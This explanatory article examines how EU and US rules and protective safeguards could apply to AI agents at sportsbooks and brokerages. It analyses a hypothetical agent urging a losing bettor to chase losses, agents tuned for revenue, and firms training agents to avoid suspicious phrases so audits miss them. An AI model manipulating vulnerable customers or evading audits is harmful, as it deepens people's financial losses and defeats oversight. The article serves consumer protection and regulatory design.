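Two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, apply to any AI system used in the EU, regardless of what it sells. Each has several conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them.

| Condition | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
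| Effect on behaviour | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so |
| Effect on the decision | Leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to cause harm. But under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A licensed sportsbook would rely on that passage.

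The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they indicate how regulators are likely to read the law. According to the guidelines, significant harm can be financial or psychological as well as physical, and assessors should consider how severe and lasting it is, how it accumulates and how vulnerable the people affected are. The guidelines also state that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training even if nobody designed them. That would be relevant to an agent that engineers had tuned to increase the number of customers who bet after a chat.

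### One losing bettor under each rule

Suppose Erik has lost €600 on football in one evening and tells a sportsbook's agent that he is behind on his rent. The agent could reply in two ways.

- **Reply A:** "I'd put €200 on the late game to win some of it back."
- **Reply B:** "Don't stop now. After a run like that, you're due a win."

If Erik lived in New York and the Commission adopted its March wording, Reply A would probably be illegal because the agent suggests both a bet and an amount. Reply B would probably be legal because it suggests neither, although it may be more manipulative. The Massachusetts data rule would not cover Reply B either, since that reply promotes no specific wager or offer. The rule would cover Reply A only if the agent used Erik's data and the operator knew, or should have expected, that the system made the platform more addictive.

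EU law is better suited to Reply B. Its statement is false, because a losing run does not make the next bet more likely to win, and a regulator could call it a deceptive technique. Reply A contains no obvious falsehood, but it could still fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerability because Erik has just told the agent about his rent. Under the guidelines, a person's economic situation includes temporary difficulties such as excessive debt. The Act does not list gambling addiction as a vulnerability, so a regulator would have to argue that it amounts to a disability or has left the customer in a vulnerable economic situation.

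The regulator would then have to show that Erik would otherwise have stopped. Suppose the sportsbook ran a trial in which 300 of 1,000 losing customers kept betting without such messages and 360 of 1,000 kept betting with them. If the messages made nobody stop, 60 of those 360 people continued because of them. That would be strong evidence that the agent changes behaviour, but the chance that any particular customer who kept betting, such as Erik, did so because of the agent would be only one in six. The Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator might rely on the trial without proving what Erik would have done, though only the sportsbook could easily run one.

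Significant harm would be similarly hard to prove. If the sportsbook keeps 5% of stakes, a €200 bet costs Erik €10 on average, which is unlikely to count as significant. Three such bets a night on a hundred nights would cost him €3,000. Each of the agent's messages might look trivial on its own, so a regulator would need records of months of conversations and bets. Erik's rent arrears would strengthen the case, because he could lose his home over €3,000.

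### The planned Digital Fairness Act

Older EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. Most such practices are banned if they are likely to make an average consumer make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made. Reply B might be easier to challenge under that law than under the AI Act, though its penalties are usually lower.

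The European Commission wants to extend this protection with a Digital Fairness Act. A 2024 review found gaps in how consumer law deals with dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. It estimated that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a legislative proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so firms are unlikely to face new duties under the act for some years.

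A law of this kind could cover agents that encourage customers without suggesting a bet or lying, if it banned designs that exploit customers' distress to keep them playing. Whether it will depends on the wording, which gambling companies will have plenty of time to comment on.

### Protective advice and easy workarounds

A broad ban on AI-tailored suggestions could stop an agent from giving useful advice. Under New York's March wording, an agent could presumably offer Erik a deposit limit, which is neither a promotion nor a wager. But if he were about to bet €200, the agent could not tell him to bet €20 instead, because €20 is also a suggested amount. It also could not tell him that a single bet would cost him less on average than the parlay he had asked for, if that counted as suggesting the single bet.

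The Commission could allow suggestions that lower the stake or the expected loss, but it would need to specify the baseline. Otherwise an agent could propose €500 to a customer who had meant to stake €50, then "reduce" the bet to €200 when he hesitates. Using the customer's average stake over the past month as the baseline would make this harder, though a heavy gambler's average may already be more than he can afford.

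Operators could get around narrow bans. If a rule covers only messages that AI sends, an operator could have AI draft the message and a VIP host send it, though the Massachusetts definition would cover this because it includes partly automated systems. If a rule covers only personalised bets, the operator could show every customer the same list of popular parlays and have a friendly AI agent praise whichever one the customer picks. This doesn't need any customer data, and customers might find it just as hard to resist as a personalised bet.

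## Which safeguards could be applied to AI agents

Rules about what an agent may say are easy to get around, so the most promising safeguards work regardless of what it says. Researchers have tested several such safeguards on ordinary gambling sites, often with disappointing results. None of those trials included a conversational agent, so any conclusions about agents drawn from them are inferences.

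### Limits the agent cannot change

A spending limit protects a customer from a persuasive agent only if the agent can't raise it, so the payment system, not the language model, would have to enforce it. The agent could be allowed to display or lower the limit, but not to encourage the customer to raise it.

Prompting customers to set their own limits did not reduce their losses in the best trial so far. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 new customers of Paf, an operator based in Finland's Åland Islands, who mainly played online slots. The site prompted a random selection of them to set a deposit limit at registration or around their first deposit. Up to 45% of prompted customers set a limit, compared with 6.5% of the others. Over 90 days, the two groups lost about the same amount, including when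 only the most active tenth of each group was compared.

The margin of error is wide enough that the prompts could have cut losses by about a fifth among customers who lost money. But customers chose their own limits, and roughly a third of those who set one later raised or removed it. The site showed customers a link for changing their limit when they reached it, and an agent that offered to change it for them would make this even easier.

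Mandatory limits look more promising, although the evidence for them does not come from randomised trials. Norway's state operator, Norsk Tipping, stops customers from losing more than 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) a month, or 2,000 kroner if they are aged 18 to 20, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) noticed in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* that the number of very long sessions on Norsk Tipping's site jumped on 1 May. They attribute this partly to heavy gamblers who had reached their April loss limit and were waiting for the new month.

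Those gamblers may have played elsewhere in the meantime. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that very few of 2,352 surveyed Norsk Tipping customers said they had done so, but a survey of current customers would miss anyone who had left for good. A limit that covers every operator is harder to evade. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* describes a German limit of €1,000 a month across all licensed sports betting sites, and a Belgian limit of €200 a week on each site, which would let someone with accounts at five sites deposit €1,000 a week.

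The size of a deposit limit also matters. The sportsbook bwin imposed deposit limits on all its customers, but *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 exceeded them in two years. A limit that high has almost no effect. A low one would annoy wealthy customers who can afford to lose more, so *One size does not fit all* suggests basing limits on income.

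A brokerage would need a different kind of limit, because forcing a customer to sell after prices fall could lock in losses. The brokerage could instead block new borrowing and new deposits into the account the agent trades from, while leaving the customer's existing investments in place.

### Delays before risky orders

Apps could delay risky orders. If a customer has just lost $400 on options and tells the agent to buy another $800 worth, the agent could prepare the order, but the app would hold it for 15 minutes and let him cancel with one tap. The app could also delay orders made with borrowed money, or the fifth bet in ten minutes.

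Hopfgartner and colleagues tested something similar on Norsk Tipping's site, which already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. They randomly assigned 21,129 players to breaks of different lengths and recorded 156,989 breaks over five weeks. The table shows how long players stayed away after a break ended, and how much they bet in the hour after it compared with the hour before.

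| Length of break | Median extra time away | Longest quarter stayed away at least | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | −19% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes | −19% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes | −17% |

Longer breaks kept people away for longer but didn't reduce their betting afterwards any more than shorter breaks did. Betting fell by almost a fifth in every group, probably because breaks interrupt unusually intense sessions, which tend to calm down anyway. Telling players how much they had lost that day had no clear effect. A log-out button lengthened the time away by about 24%, so an agent might do more good by offering to close the app than by telling customers how much they have lost.

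*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) also found that only a fraction of the benefit remained once the site returned to 90-second breaks, mainly among players who had been through many long ones. Breaks can also backfire. In a laboratory study cited in the paper, 141 students reported stronger cravings after an eight-minute break than after a three-minute one, though they had played simulated blackjack for only 15 minutes.

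Any delay on orders should apply to the whole account, because a customer could avoid an agent-only delay by entering the order himself. The app should also add related orders together, so that an agent can't avoid a delay on large orders by splitting them up. The main drawback is that prices can move during the delay. A 15-minute wait could be expensive for someone trying to sell a falling share or repay a loan, so the delay should apply only to orders that increase risk.

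### Confirmation screens and warnings

A confirmation screen is quicker than a delay, but customers can tap through it without reading it, as the ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson did with his first warning from DraftKings. The information on the screen seems to matter less than its designers hope.

Newall (2020) reported three randomised experiments on "when the fun stops, stop", a slogan that British gambling companies put in their advertising. None found that it reduced gambling. In one, people who saw it bet a larger share of their money.

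A trial with more carefully written messages found a small benefit, but only in what people said they would do. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a simulated betting site. Messages that presented safety tools as something for everyone raised the share who intended to take a protective step, such as setting up a safer gambling tool, from 21.1% to 24.5%. They did not do significantly better than a message adapted from a real operator's site, but that message clearly explained what support was available, whereas the industry more often uses short slogans. Participants had no money at stake, and the researchers regard the result as an upper limit on the likely change in behaviour.

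Some evidence favours specific warnings. In a laboratory test with 45 casual gamblers, people bet less after a message about their own losses, but a general warning made no difference (McGivern, Hussain and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*). *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, which combined the results of earlier studies, found a moderate effect overall but cautioned that this might not carry over to real gambling. The Norwegian result for feedback on losses, from thousands of people playing with their own money, is a good reason for that caution.

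An agent could still easily add "you have lost $400 tonight" to a confirmation, but a regulator shouldn't accept it as a substitute for a limit.

### No unprompted invitations

One safeguard would bar an agent from discussing a trade or bet until the customer raises it. The agent could not open a chat with news of a rising share, or end an answer about last night's match by offering a parlay for tonight's. Britain already lets gambling customers refuse direct marketing, but a ban would protect people who never change their settings.

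One possible safeguard is to let agents reply to customers but not start conversations. The support for this comes from experiments on trading apps, in which push notifications led people to trade more and, at one real broker, to take slightly larger positions relative to their own money. No trial has compared an agent that starts conversations with one that only replies.

Firms could get round a ban on unrequested messages by persuading customers to ask for them in advance. A "daily briefing" that the app switches on at registration would technically count as requested. A stricter ban would let customers request alerts only about particular facts, such as a 5% fall in a share they own, and would forbid the agent from attaching a suggested order.

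Customers would lose some useful prompts, such as a reminder to rebalance a portfolio that has become too risky. An exception could allow messages that help customers reduce risk, including a warning that their broker is about to sell their shares to recover a loan.

### No revenue among the agent's targets

Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, argues that the question about AI in gambling is "what objective we allow it to optimize", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*. The SEC's withdrawn proposal on conflicts of interest was based on a similar idea. If this idea were applied to agents, firms would not be able to train an agent to produce trades or bets, or judge it by how many it produced.

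No trial has directly tested this safeguard, but in the study of sponsored books, the instruction to persuade had a far larger effect than the chat format. Training an agent to increase revenue might have a similar effect without a written instruction.

A ban on training agents on revenue data would be hard to enforce because many other measures rise with revenue. Suppose customers are equally satisfied with two versions of a firm's agent, but 30% of chats lead to a trade with the first version and 36% with the second. Neither version was trained on revenue, but a manager who sees those figures may well release the second. The ban would therefore have to cover the choice between versions as well as the training data. It would also have to cover close substitutes for revenue, such as the number of abandoned bets, which FanDuel uses to judge AceAI.

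Engineers need some data on orders to find faults. If a button stops working, for example, completed orders fall and customers who want to sell can't. A firm could monitor for such faults by measuring how often the agent correctly carries out orders that customers have already specified. This measure would not reward the agent for producing more orders.

### A duty to notice harm and stop

An agent can read messages that an ordinary monitoring system might overlook, such as one about unpaid rent. It would also need the customer's betting records, because many people in trouble never mention it. Models that use those records to detect gambling problems still make many mistakes.

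Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, compared five models on customers of a North American gambling site who had filled in a standard questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index. They left out people who played only lotteries. Of the remaining 963, about 17% scored as problem gamblers. The table shows four of the models.

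| Model | Problem gamblers it flagged | Flags that were correct | All customers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52% | 23% | 67% |
| Random forest | 10% | 27% | 82% |
| Gradient boosting | 17% | 36% | 83% |
| Support vector machine | 3% | 17% | 83% |

The last column is misleading, because a model that flagged nobody would still classify about 83% of customers correctly. Logistic regression looks worst in that column but was arguably the most useful model. Even so, it missed almost half of the problem gamblers, and 77% of its flags were false alarms. These figures are rough, since the researchers tested the models on only a fifth of the sample, or about 190 people. Auer also works for neccton, whose risk-scoring software the sportsbook Fanatics uses, so he had no obvious reason to understate the models' accuracy.

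Other models did better in a study of 1,470 Australian bettors, summarised in the University of Sydney's *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*. They correctly identified 65% to 76% of high-risk customers, and 33% to 50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk. The models' score for distinguishing high-risk customers from others, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.75 to 0.85 when they also used survey answers about how satisfied customers were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they held. An agent could ask both questions in a few seconds, though customers might answer less honestly if they expected to lose access.

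All these models are trained on questionnaire answers or similar substitutes for a diagnosis. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a review of the field, notes that none of the studies it covers checked their results against clinical diagnoses. The models are also trained on data about gamblers, so a brokerage could not assume that they would work on options traders.

Gamblers seem willing to accept many false alarms. In a survey by Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Canadian gamblers wanted a system to identify at least 74% of people with a gambling problem and to clear at least 69% of those without one. If 30 of 1,000 customers have a problem, a system that just met this standard would flag 22 of them and about 300 others, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

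The Sydney researchers therefore recommend using the models to offer proportionate support, without labelling anyone a problem gambler. When a model flags a customer, the agent could stop building parlays and offer a limit while staff review the account. Customers flagged by mistake would lose only the agent's help with parlays for a day or two.

Research on self-exclusion suggests that a short break from gambling may not achieve much. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which a seven-day exclusion from gambling sites reduced cravings but did not change how people gambled soon afterwards. In another study it reviews, more than two-thirds of online poker players who excluded themselves later returned. Those who return may spend as much as they did before, according to research cited in *Self-reported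 Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling*. An agent should therefore take extra care with customers returning from a break, and certainly should not offer them a bonus for coming back.

Firms could weaken the duty by setting a very high threshold for a flag. Riley and colleagues cite a study of gambling venues in which staff intervened properly in only 7% of cases where players showed signs of a problem. The researchers suspected that the venues' financial interests were part of the reason, and a sportsbook running an agent would have the same interests.

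### Disclosure of conflicts

Disclosure is the cheapest of these safeguards but one of the least reliable. Telling investors that a bank had an interest in their choice did not detectably weaken the influence of the bank's chatbot. A more specific notice might work better, such as one comparing the sportsbook's expected cut of a parlay with its expected cut of a single bet, but nobody appears to have tested this in a betting assistant.

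An agent could show customers a notice of how much the firm earns from a bet or trade, but it could then undermine the notice by calling a parlay a bargain. In a brokerage, the firm's revenue is also a poor guide to the customer's risk. A broker might earn less than a dollar from an option that costs the customer $500 and expires worthless. A customer who sees only the broker's share may conclude that little is at stake, so the notice should also state the most the customer could lose.

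### Conversations open to audit

FINRA already suggests that brokers log their AI systems' prompts and outputs. To be useful in an audit, the log would also need to record what the agent knew about the customer and what the customer did next. For example, without the account history, an auditor could not tell that the agent said "nice pick" to a customer who had just lost his rent money.

Random checks can miss rare problems. If an agent encourages a customer to chase losses in one conversation in 1,000, an auditor who reads 500 at random has a 61% chance of finding no cases. If the auditor samples only conversations that followed a large loss, and one in 50 of those contains such encouragement, reading 200 gives a 98% chance of finding at least one case.

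Audits would not prevent the first harm, and firms that expect them may train agents to avoid suspicious phrases while still steering customers by leaving out information. Audits would also put customers' privacy at risk, because people tell agents about debts, illness and divorce, and stored conversations can leak or be used for marketing. Firms could remove names before auditors read the conversations and bar any other use of the records.

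### A test before release

Kasra Ghaharian of the International Gaming Institute told the Washington Examiner that he would like regulators to require safety evaluations of language models that deal with gambling customers. He did not describe a particular test, but such a test could directly measure how much a model increases customers' risk-taking.

1. The firm opens a waiting list for the agent, gives it to a random half of the people who join and leaves the rest with the ordinary app for eight weeks. Using a waiting list means that most people who receive the agent will actually use it.
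2. Before the test begins, the firm tells the regulator which results it will measure and how large an increase in risk would be unacceptable.
3. It records each customer's share of money in risky products, average stake or order size, deposits and losses, including for people who stop using the agent.
4. An independent analyst compares the two groups.

The simplest result to compare is the share of customers who place at least one high-risk order, such as a short-dated option or a parlay. If that share is *p* in the ordinary app and the test should detect a change of *d*, the number of people it needs is roughly

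people per group = 2 × 7.85 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice of a 5% risk of a false alarm when the agent has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size *d*. With a baseline of 50% and a change of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or 1,570.

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 393 |
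| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,813 |
| 1 point | 39,250 |

Even the largest of these tests would be feasible for a company the size of Robinhood.

Changes in stakes are harder to detect because a few customers bet far more than everyone else. Suppose the average weekly stake is $100 with a standard deviation of $400. With 1,570 people per group, the test would reliably detect only an increase of $40 or more. Detecting a $10 increase would take about 25,000 people per group. Actual losses also depend on luck, so the analyst should report expected losses and deposits too. Ivanova and colleagues recommend deposits as the main measure for future trials because they more closely reflect how much a customer has decided to spend.

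A firm should have to rule out an increase in risk-taking above the regulator's maximum. Finding no significant difference should not be enough, because a very small test would rarely find one. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the maximum is 5 points, an agent with a measured increase of 1 point would pass, because the true increase is unlikely to exceed 4.5 points. An agent with a measured increase of 2 points would fail or need a larger test.

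A firm could also test a restrained agent and then release a livelier one, so it would have to repeat the test after any major change to the agent's model, persona or targets. The delay would leave some customers without useful help for eight weeks. The analyst would also have to count options and borrowing separately from more sensible risks, such as moving idle cash into a broad stock fund, so that a helpful agent didn't fail the test.

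### A separate test for vulnerable customers

An agent could pass this test and still seriously harm a small minority of customers. Suppose 3% of customers have a gambling problem, and the agent raises the share of them who place high-risk bets from 50% to 70% without affecting anyone else. The share of all customers who place such bets rises by only 0.6 percentage points. The firm would need about 109,000 people in each test group to detect that increase. A test that included only customers with a gambling problem could detect the 20-point increase with about 98 people per group.

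The firm would have to find those people with a questionnaire. If it instead used a model whose flags were right only 23% of the time, the 20-point effect would shrink to 4.6 points among the people it flagged, and the test would need more than 1,800 people per group.

Tests on simulated customers could catch some problems before real customers use an agent. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models common questions about money and health, then had another model rate the safety of the answers. When the rater had no information about the user, the answers averaged about 5 out of 7. When it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of low income, debts and isolation, the same answers scored about 3. Adding personal details to the questions didn't fully close the gap. The exact scores depend on which model does the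 rating, but they fell for all three models and both subjects.

Tests with simulated customers would not show how real people respond, because simulated customers can't lose money. But a firm could hardly justify giving compulsive gamblers an agent it suspects of harming them just to measure the harm. It could begin by having participants use a simulated app with small sums that the researchers provide, under the supervision of an ethics board and with counsellors available. If the agent is already on the market, the firm could switch it off for a random half of the customers who report a gambling problem, which would expose nobody to a risk they didn't already face.
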